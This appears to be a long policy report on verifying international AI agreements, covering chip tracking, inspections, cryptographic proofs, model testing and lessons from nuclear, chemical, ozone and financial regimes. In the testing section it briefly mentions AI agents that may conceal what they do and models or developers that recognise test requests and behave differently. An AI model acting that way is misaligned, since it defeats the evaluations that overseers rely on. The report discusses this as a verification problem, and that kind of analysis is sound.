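- Developers must keep safeguards running on every model in use. Inspectors need evidence from daily operation, since a developer could switch off a filter the day after a visit.

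The training limit is the easiest to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually running for several months in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Safeguards are harder to check because they are software, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are on.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe in detail how the checks might fit together. Most of them work at RAND, an American research institute, which put the study out as a working paper before formal peer review. They divide the task into four claims that a country would have to prove:

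1. Its chips did the work that it reported.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The chips in its known data centres did no other large job.
4. It has no large hidden data centres.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a false report but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build one, and the whole system would have roughly a 30% chance of catching the violation.

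### Finding the chips

Checking would start with declarations, in which each country lists its large data centres and their owners, and developers report what they used the data centres for. A list of sites is much less sensitive than a model's weights, so governments might agree to share it early. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with other evidence, since a declaration proves nothing by itself.

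Chip records are one source of evidence about whether countries are keeping an AI agreement. A register could track every advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

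Chips that companies have already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Barnett estimates that a million chips would be enough to train at least ten frontier models, though the missing ones are probably scattered among many owners.

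A location check can help establish where a chip is, which its owner's name doesn't reveal. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But if a chip doesn't reply, inspectors know that something may be wrong but not where to look. Meanwhile, American officials rely mostly on investigations after the event. By mid-November 2026, Trump had ordered three crackdowns that year on companies suspected of moving Nvidia chips to China illegally, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

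Satellite images can reveal undeclared sites without the host country's consent. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 10 megawatts of electricity and cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

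Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The utility would also have to share its records, so this method needs the host country's cooperation.

Sites can be harder to detect than these figures suggest if a government is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, the range Barnett thinks a frontier model needs. But their detection threshold rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

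Checking compliance also gets harder every year, because better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, addresses this by requiring monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips use only about as much electricity as 16 American homes, so monitors would have to rely on chip registers and informants to find small sites.

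### Checking what the chips compute

On-site inspection is ready now, and the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies have long used it. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and look for broken seals. They can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, and they can't be there all the time.

Baker and colleagues propose equipment to monitor the chips between inspectors' visits. Sensors could measure how much power the chips use, and devices on the network cables could record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would then check whether the reported work explains the readings. They could also repeat a randomly chosen part of a training run on their own chips to see whether they get nearly the same result.

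Engineers could add some of this equipment to existing data centres, but nobody has shown that it would work against a determined cheat. For instance, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the customers in that test were not trying to disguise their work.

Chips could also record their own use. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of every large job. This would give inspectors the most direct evidence, but they would have to trust a chip that belongs to the country they are inspecting. Today's features are designed mainly to protect customers who share a data centre, not to stop an owner with time and a laboratory from tampering with the chip. Baker and colleagues report that researchers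 found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep working for years with few or no such guarantees.

AI chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it would be enough if tampering left traces. A government with a good laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands without anyone noticing would be very difficult. The greater danger is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing, because every chip would then have it.

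If no other method gives enough confidence, a country can switch off its AI chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing, but the country could no longer use AI in its hospitals, offices and laboratories.

People may be the best source on what a country is hiding. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, though informants need protection from their own government. If 500 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. Each person's chance of reporting would be much lower in a country that imprisons informants. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so other governments might notice if a group of them disappeared from public work.

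### What is ready and what is not

The table combines Ansari's ratings of hardware methods with Baker and colleagues' judgements about the others.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a country admits to having and doing | Usable now | The country may lie |
| Chip register | Who owns each new chip | A few years of ordinary engineering | Misses many chips already sold |
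| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | A few years of ordinary engineering | The chip has to answer |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Usable now | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips and state of the seals | Usable now | Little evidence of what the chips compute |
| Sensors and network devices | Whether reported work explains the activity | Needs research | Untested against a determined cheat |
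| Security features in chips | A signed record of what the chip ran | Needs research, then years to spread | Flaws are hard to repair |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that many people know about | Usable now | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Joint testing of models | Dangerous abilities of a particular model | Usable now if the developer agrees | Covers only the model that testers receive |

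The methods that would provide the strongest evidence of compliance with a treaty are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that the chip features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, the features would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks that by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, chip manufacturing may have spread too widely for governments to insist on such features.

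These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, but the engineering paper *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also describes proposals for enforcing rules through chips as mostly policy ideas that engineers could not yet build.

Joint testing has made more practical progress. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said in spring 2026 that it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that American and Chinese officials would meet around the time of their leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A planned system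 for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents was not yet working a few days before the leaders' meeting.

Outside auditors could add to domestic experience with checking AI companies. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Each company will choose its own auditor, and the auditors will not give foreign governments any access.

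### Inspection and secrecy

To confirm how a developer trained a model, an inspector would ideally see its weights, training data and code. These are the developer's most valuable secrets, and an inspector who copied the weights could run the model in their own country. Monitoring devices are also risky, because a rival could build spying or sabotage functions into them. A country may therefore resist inspection even if it is keeping the agreement.

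One solution is a sealed room with computers that both sides trust. The inspecting country supplies and guards the computers, so it knows the test is genuine. The developer's country controls everything that leaves the room and lets out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Some chips offer a version of this called confidential computing, which encrypts each side's data and runs only a program both have approved. Baker and colleagues report that AISI has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

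Mathematics may offer another solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an AI model it could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the developer cannot later find different weights that match it.
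2. The inspector chooses the test questions.
3. The developer runs the model on them and produces a proof that a model matching the commitment achieved the reported score.
4. The inspector checks the proof, which takes far less computing power than running the test again.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a method of this kind for large language models. Other proofs could show that a particular answer came from the committed model, or that the developer carried out every training step as claimed. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an advantage of proving only the final score is that the computation required doesn't increase with the number of training steps.

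Proving how a model was made is much harder than proving what it answered, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit system that handles a recommendation model and MobileNet v2, an image-recognition network. Both models are far smaller than a frontier model.

Even a perfect proof covers only the model that the developer committed to. A country could prove that one model was harmless and train another elsewhere, so it would still have to account for its other chips. Military sites are the hardest to check. Barnett points out that a government with no secret AI programme may be unable to prove that it has none without opening its bases, and rivals could reasonably doubt its word.

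### What a treaty on training would miss

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would intrude on ordinary businesses and even home computers, and small violations could fall within the measurements' margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when people use it on a small scale.

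Much of the misuse seen so far would fall below that limit. The spies who used Claude in 2025 needed an account but no data centre of their own. A gang that downloads an open-weight model can run it on a few chips. People who make sexual deepfakes mostly use simple apps. A government that watches its own citizens can run existing models on its own computers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that retraining an existing model also takes little computing power, typically less than 1% of what the original training used. If the original training took 10,000 chips, someone could retrain the model in the same time on fewer than 100, which would fit in that 12-metre container. Barnett's draft regime would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous.

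Legal limits on training also don't cover the computing power a model uses afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and finds that commercial technology for 15 of them is already in use. But they work only if the company that runs the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. Ansari considers none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Retraining also removes any safeguards inside the model, though a hosting company can still check accounts.

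Governments could try to verify safeguards on large hosted services, for example by examining a sample of users' prompts and the model's replies. This would target misuse more directly than a limit on training. But it would expose private conversations, and users banned from a service could switch to a downloaded model that inspectors never see.

A training treaty would still protect people indirectly. A capability that no developer has created cannot leak, and delaying the newest models would probably delay open-weight copies too. Baker and colleagues see the purpose of verification as overseeing the newest models so that defenders can understand and use them before they spread. They don't expect it to hold back dangerous capabilities indefinitely, because chips and training methods keep improving. A hospital, for example, would have more time to repair its software before criminals get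 the next generation of models, but it would have no protection from the models they already have.

### What a test can prove

An agreement that requires testing before release depends on what the tests can show. Tests tend to understate what models can do, so failing to elicit a dangerous capability is weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer that wants a low score also has an incentive to test less thoroughly.

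Testing safeguards raises a statistical problem as well. Suppose testers make 300 harmful requests, chosen at random from those users might make, and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model that failed once in 100 requests would pass such a test about 5% of the time. If the public made a million harmful requests a year, up to 10,000 might succeed. Attackers also look for requests that work and share them, rather than choosing requests at random.

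A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass, but withholding them may make the developer worry that inspectors are using the test to extract its secrets. Testing the public version of a model avoids this worry, but Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers' requests and answer them differently. Such a test would also miss versions that the company or its government uses in private. If the UN Scientific Panel is right that training can lead AI agents to conceal what they do, an agent's good behaviour in a test is even weaker evidence.

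Each result also applies only to the version the testers examined. New tests could cover later changes, such as connecting the model to new software, if somebody reports those changes.

Negotiators would also have to turn a goal such as "no help with biological weapons" into a score that a model must not exceed. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, separate from verification. Even if inspectors could prove that a model scored below the limit, the limit might be set at the wrong level.

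## What do older international regimes show about the chances?

The methods inspectors would use under an AI agreement are largely untested, but governments have decades of experience with rules for other dangerous technologies. The table compares five regimes, meaning sets of international rules and the bodies that run them.

| Regime | What it controls | Who checks | What a breach costs | What members gain | Record |
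|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (treaty in force since 1970) | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | International inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council, sanctions, sometimes war | Civilian nuclear technology; some assurance about rivals | Nine nuclear-armed states; Iraq hid a programme and North Korea left |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Poison gases and their ingredients | International inspectors | Loss of voting rights; sanctions by other states | Trade in restricted chemicals; some assurance about rivals | All declared stocks destroyed by 2023; Syria used gas after joining |
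| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Germs and toxins as weapons | Nobody | A complaint to the Security Council | A shared norm | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Governments report; scientists measure the air | Loss of trade in the chemicals | Trade, and money for poorer states | About 99% of the chemicals phased out |
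| Financial Action Task Force (1989) | Laws and supervision against money laundering | Officials from other members | Public listing, after which banks pull back | Easier access to world banking | Laws changed almost everywhere; effect on crime unclear |

### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, they may obtain civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections but cannot punish anyone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, says enforcement is up to the participating states.

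Iraq exposed a serious flaw in the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme there, even though the country had a full safeguards agreement. According to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, some of the work had gone on in buildings next to ones under inspection. The review puts most of the blame on the design of the system, under which inspectors concentrated on what states declared. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but the IAEA had no hard information, and national governments held the little that existed.

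Iraq had a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but war damage stopped it. An IAEA report concluded that inspectors could readily have detected such a diversion and that no safeguarded fuel had gone missing. Safeguards worked fairly well for the material they covered but gave inspectors almost no view of anything else. An AI agency that inspected only declared data centres would have the same problem with undeclared ones.

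Fixing the flaw took until 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year review that led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept it, and some do because other countries require it for nuclear cooperation. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

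Even with these powers, inspectors can seldom rule out a hidden programme. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, and the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, about four in ten of the 182 that had accepted comprehensive safeguards. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. The number was still 75 when the EU addressed the agency's board in June 2026.

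In the five recognised nuclear powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. Two of those five, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would have less power to inspect those developers than developers in most other countries.

North Korea showed that a state can also leave a regime. In 1992, inspectors could not verify its first declaration of nuclear material. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the decision, and left in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, so a country can obtain technology as a member and then abandon the promise it made in return. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return to North Korea "if and when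 requested" among the agency's tasks.

In Iran, enforcement has ended inspection, at least for now. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in June 2025 that Iran had not met its obligations. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month and attacked again between February and April 2026. Iran wrote in February that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, reports that the agency stopped its checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 28 February. France, Germany, Britain and the United States then brought another resolution to the board, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

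In contrast to these failures, few states have acquired nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975, and nine have them today. His guess is a poor measure of what would have happened without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because many governments that signed it never wanted a bomb. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) estimates how strongly governments favoured such commitments in the first place, and finds that members of the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after allowing for those preferences. That is decent evidence that the treaty had an effect, although nobody can observe a government's preferences directly.

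### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon for all its members, including the great powers. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes in all.

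It is unclear how much of this the convention caused. The United States and Russia had held more than nine-tenths of the declared tonnage, and in 1985, before the convention existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American share. Chemical weapons were also of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. The convention probably did more to reassure each side that the other was destroying its stocks, and to commit countries that had not already decided to destroy theirs.

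Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors could verify that Syria's declared chemicals were destroyed, but they could not be sure the declaration was complete or make Russia stop protecting its ally.

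The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it, and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

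AI developers could raise the same objection. Germs are small, they reproduce, and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. Model weights are also easy to copy and hide, and just as useful for peaceful work. The Paris Call and the Seoul commitments, which also lack inspectors, are closer to the biological convention than to any other regime in the table. Most states seem to have kept the biological ban, but nobody checks, and they may have complied as much because the weapons have limited military value as because they promised to.

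### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol changed industry's behaviour more than any other treaty in the table, for reasons its drafters partly planned.

The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stay out, so a country that refused to join would lose its suppliers and export customers. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply and a fund that has paid out more than $4 billion since 1991 to help their factories switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) credits the threat to trade with much of this participation, because it removed the advantage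 of staying outside. Members rarely had to carry out the threat, since nearly every country joined.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol. In their model, global ozone fell 17% by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. They assumed that use of the chemicals would have grown by 3% a year, so the results may overstate the treaty's effect, because governments might have restricted CFCs on their own.

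Some countries had begun cutting CFC emissions before the Montreal Protocol. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that the early cuts in emissions were consistent with countries acting in their own interest. On that reading, the first version of the treaty largely recorded what rich countries were willing to do anyway. This explanation is weaker for the later phases, when the limits tightened to a full ban and poorer countries had to comply as well.

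The treaty was also easier to monitor because CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists can measure total emissions without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later researchers traced at least 40% of the rise to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, according to Trager. Officials from member countries review one another's laws and how well regulators apply them, and the FATF publishes the names of countries that fall short. Countries under closer monitoring go on its "grey list", and the worst cases, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, go on its "black list".

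Banks impose much of the cost on listed countries. A bank that mishandles a risky customer may face fines in the billions and lose the partners it needs to handle dollar payments, so many banks avoid those countries altogether. Trager reports that membership has grown from 16 to 40 and that about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the standards. Shlomit Wagman similarly argues in Fortune (2026) that the standards changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty-making, because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion expensive. Both want to copy the model for AI, though Wagman is judging standards she helped to design and evaluate.

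Independent studies support part of what they say. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. They used machine learning to select which other influences on these flows to control for. Some of the estimated effect may still come from other problems in listed countries that frighten investors. Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries became more likely to change their laws.

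Evidence that these laws reduce crime is much weaker. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The laws may deter some crime in ways that seizures don't measure. Still, the FATF's record suggests that an AI standards body could get 200 jurisdictions to pass safety laws without much reducing misuse.

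### Would the same methods work on AI?

The Montreal Protocol and the FATF did the most to change what governments and firms do, and both made it expensive to stay outside. The Montreal Protocol also had the advantage that a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, industry had substitutes, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch.

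AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than CFCs did, so a small group of countries could control them. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is an attempt to organise such a group. Its ten signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security, according to VOA. But the ten don't include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, or the Netherlands, where ASML builds its chipmaking machines. China said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. If the group treats China as a target, China will probably put more effort into making its own chips, which over time would end the concentration of supply that the group relies on.

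Finished models have no such bottleneck, since anyone can copy one that is public.

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to uranium, because outsiders can detect and measure it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical way to check them. A small group running a copied model leaves no trace that outsiders could measure the way they measure CFCs in the air.

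Substitutes made the ban on CFCs tolerable. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. A safer substitute is conceivable for some hazardous AI models. A school or a law firm would lose little by using a model whose developer had removed detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Hacking skill is harder to do without, because a security team needs the same skill as a criminal to find a flaw. No company has a replacement to sell for general capability, which is what customers pay for.

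A fund like the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund could help poorer countries with security and testing, much as donors paid for smallpox eradication. It would do little to compensate a leading developer for slowing down. The ozone fund has paid out $4 billion in over three decades, which would cover ten leading AI models at a plausible price of $400 million each. The United States and China also want military and economic leadership, which money cannot easily replace.

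Denying market access is the most promising penalty for AI, since the EU can already do it. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members together open their markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Large companies would probably care about losing that many customers. Like the EU's fines, the threat would not affect a developer that sells nothing in those markets.

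Market penalties also work best on countries that depend on their trading partners more than those partners depend on them. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but had not put Russia on its grey or black list by mid-2025, despite pressure from Ukraine. Cutting off the United States or China from trade in AI would be far harder than listing a small financial centre.

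### Agencies and standards bodies for AI

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the proposals and sorts them into seven types. The table adds an existing example of each type and the main objection to applying it to AI.

| Type of institution | Existing example | Main objection for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | The UN's climate panel | Governments can ignore the findings |
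| Building political consensus and norms | UN climate conferences | Talks can go on for years without creating duties |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | The International Civil Aviation Organization | Members may adopt rules and not enforce them |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | The IAEA | States can refuse access or leave |
| Stabilising and responding to emergencies | The Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to banking | It needs prompt reports from developers, who may not know what happened |
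| Joint international research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | It may speed up dangerous capabilities or lag behind private companies |
| Distributing benefits and access | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Wider access can also reach people who misuse it |

The UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue already fill the first two rows, so the remaining debate is mostly about enforcement and regulation. Some authors want several bodies at once. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it’s too late* proposes a scientific panel, an arms-control arrangement between rivals such as the United States and China, and a board to protect stability, like the one in finance. Dividing the work would let the easier parts go ahead, but nothing would oblige the United States and China to pursue arms control.

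The best-known proposal is an agency like the IAEA. OpenAI's founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested one in spring 2023, and Guterres soon supported the idea. Mark Robinson's *The establishment of an international AI agency* (2025) argues for a dedicated body of this kind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes an institution that would do a similar job to the IAEA without copying it exactly. It would oversee safeguards built into chips so that open-weight models can keep circulating. Other proposals would pair an agency with an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear treaty.

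The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that the search for a single institution had faded within a year because AI's problems are too many-sided and the people involved too varied. The search has since resumed, as the Norwegian-Finnish call shows, but the objection is still a serious one. The IAEA mainly has to determine whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would have to deal with hacking, biology, fraud and surveillance, each of which requires different evidence. It would also depend on the consent of the states it inspected. A narrower agency that only counted chips and monitored large training runs would be easier to build, but it would miss most current misuse.

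A more drastic model would give one international organisation a monopoly on the dangerous work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare this model with a ban on proliferation and a regime of mutual inspection. They conclude that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty, and that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible. Governments that won't admit foreign inspectors seem unlikely to hand over their best laboratories.

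Trager's standards body avoids inspectors altogether. An earlier version, by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), would certify countries instead of companies, and members would limit AI imports from uncertified countries and exports of chips to them. In his December 2026 essay, Trager describes how it might work:

1. Governments create the body through a summit declaration, as the G7 did with the FATF.
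2. Members agree on safety standards. These might ban models that pose severe biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision that can halt it.
3. The body reads members' published laws to see who has adopted the standards.
4. Cloud companies and leading developers supply data that help the body to monitor compliance.
5. Members may refuse to trade with countries that fail. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips.

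Trager thinks governments could set this up within months and that Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The FATF's history supports only the first of these claims. It published its first recommendations within a year, and it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. But it did not publish its first blacklist, a penalty that governments feared, until 2000, eleven years after its creation.

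Published laws also show little about what happens inside a company, where this year's worst incidents began. The FATF learned to assess how well countries apply their laws, not just whether they have them. A reviewer of AI laws would need to do the same, and would soon face the secrecy that makes inspection difficult.

The main objection to Trager's plan is that it needs at least one of the two leading AI powers to accept an outside judgement of its laws. Trump has rejected global regulation of AI, and China has proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Other countries could start without the US and China and hope that trade draws them in later. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that such middle powers can bring governments together and draft standards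 that rivals would not propose to each other, but cannot enforce a pause. They could bar a company's hosted model from their markets if the company refused testing, but the company could still train its next model.

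## What would fair and appropriate use of AI require?

International standards could reduce misuse and still leave most of the world with little access to AI, or with AI that works badly in their languages. Whether that would be unfair depends on which of four questions "fair" refers to:

- How do decisions made with AI treat the people they affect?
- Who can use AI, and who gains from it?
- Who bears its risks and costs?
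- Who has a say in the rules?

A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. People in Barbados could have excellent, cheap chatbots and still have no influence over how the developers change them.

Governments easily agree on fairness while the word stays vague. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that humanity must share AI equitably, according to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026). Almost every theory of justice is compatible with that statement, but the theories differ on how to divide anything specific.

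### When a use is appropriate

Two international texts supply most of the standards for appropriate use. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021 with the support of all its member states, though it binds none of them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force. Together they suggest four tests:

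- The purpose must be lawful and legitimate. UNESCO's text opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- The method must be proportionate, which means that it goes no further than the purpose requires, suits the setting and rests on sound science.
- A person or organisation must remain responsible. UNESCO adds that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI.
- People must be able to contest the result. Under the convention, states must give them enough information to challenge a decision that relied substantially on AI, and a way to complain to an authority.

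A Dutch case shows how a system can pass one test and fail others. The government's SyRI system combined records from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose. But it found that the law behind SyRI intruded too far on private life, partly because the government would not reveal how the system calculated risk, which made scores hard to contest.

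A tool that passes the proportionality test in French may fail it in Tigrinya, a language spoken by about 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research in which machine translation into or out of Tigrinya turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

### Equal treatment in decisions

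Treating people equally is hard because several reasonable definitions of equal treatment conflict. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to flag likely fraud in two districts with 1,000 claimants each. In district A, 200 claimants are cheating, and in district B, 50 are. In both districts, the tool catches 80% of the cheats, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty.

In district A the tool flags 160 cheats and 40 honest people, or 5% of the 800 honest claimants. In district B it flags 40 cheats and 10 honest people, or about 1% of the 950 honest claimants. An honest person in district A is nearly five times as likely to be falsely accused, although 80% of the people flagged in each district are cheats. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that a tool that makes mistakes can't equalize both measures when the underlying rates of cheating differ. Better engineering can reduce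 errors but can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

Theories of justice give different advice about the benefits office:

- Someone who wants equal shares would make the risk of false accusation the same in both districts. The office would then have to apply different cut-offs, and a flag would no longer mean the same thing.
- Someone who wants enough for all would set a maximum risk that no honest claimant should face, and would not mind if one district stayed further below it.
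- Someone who gives priority to the worst off would count a wrongly stopped payment as more serious when the family is poorer.
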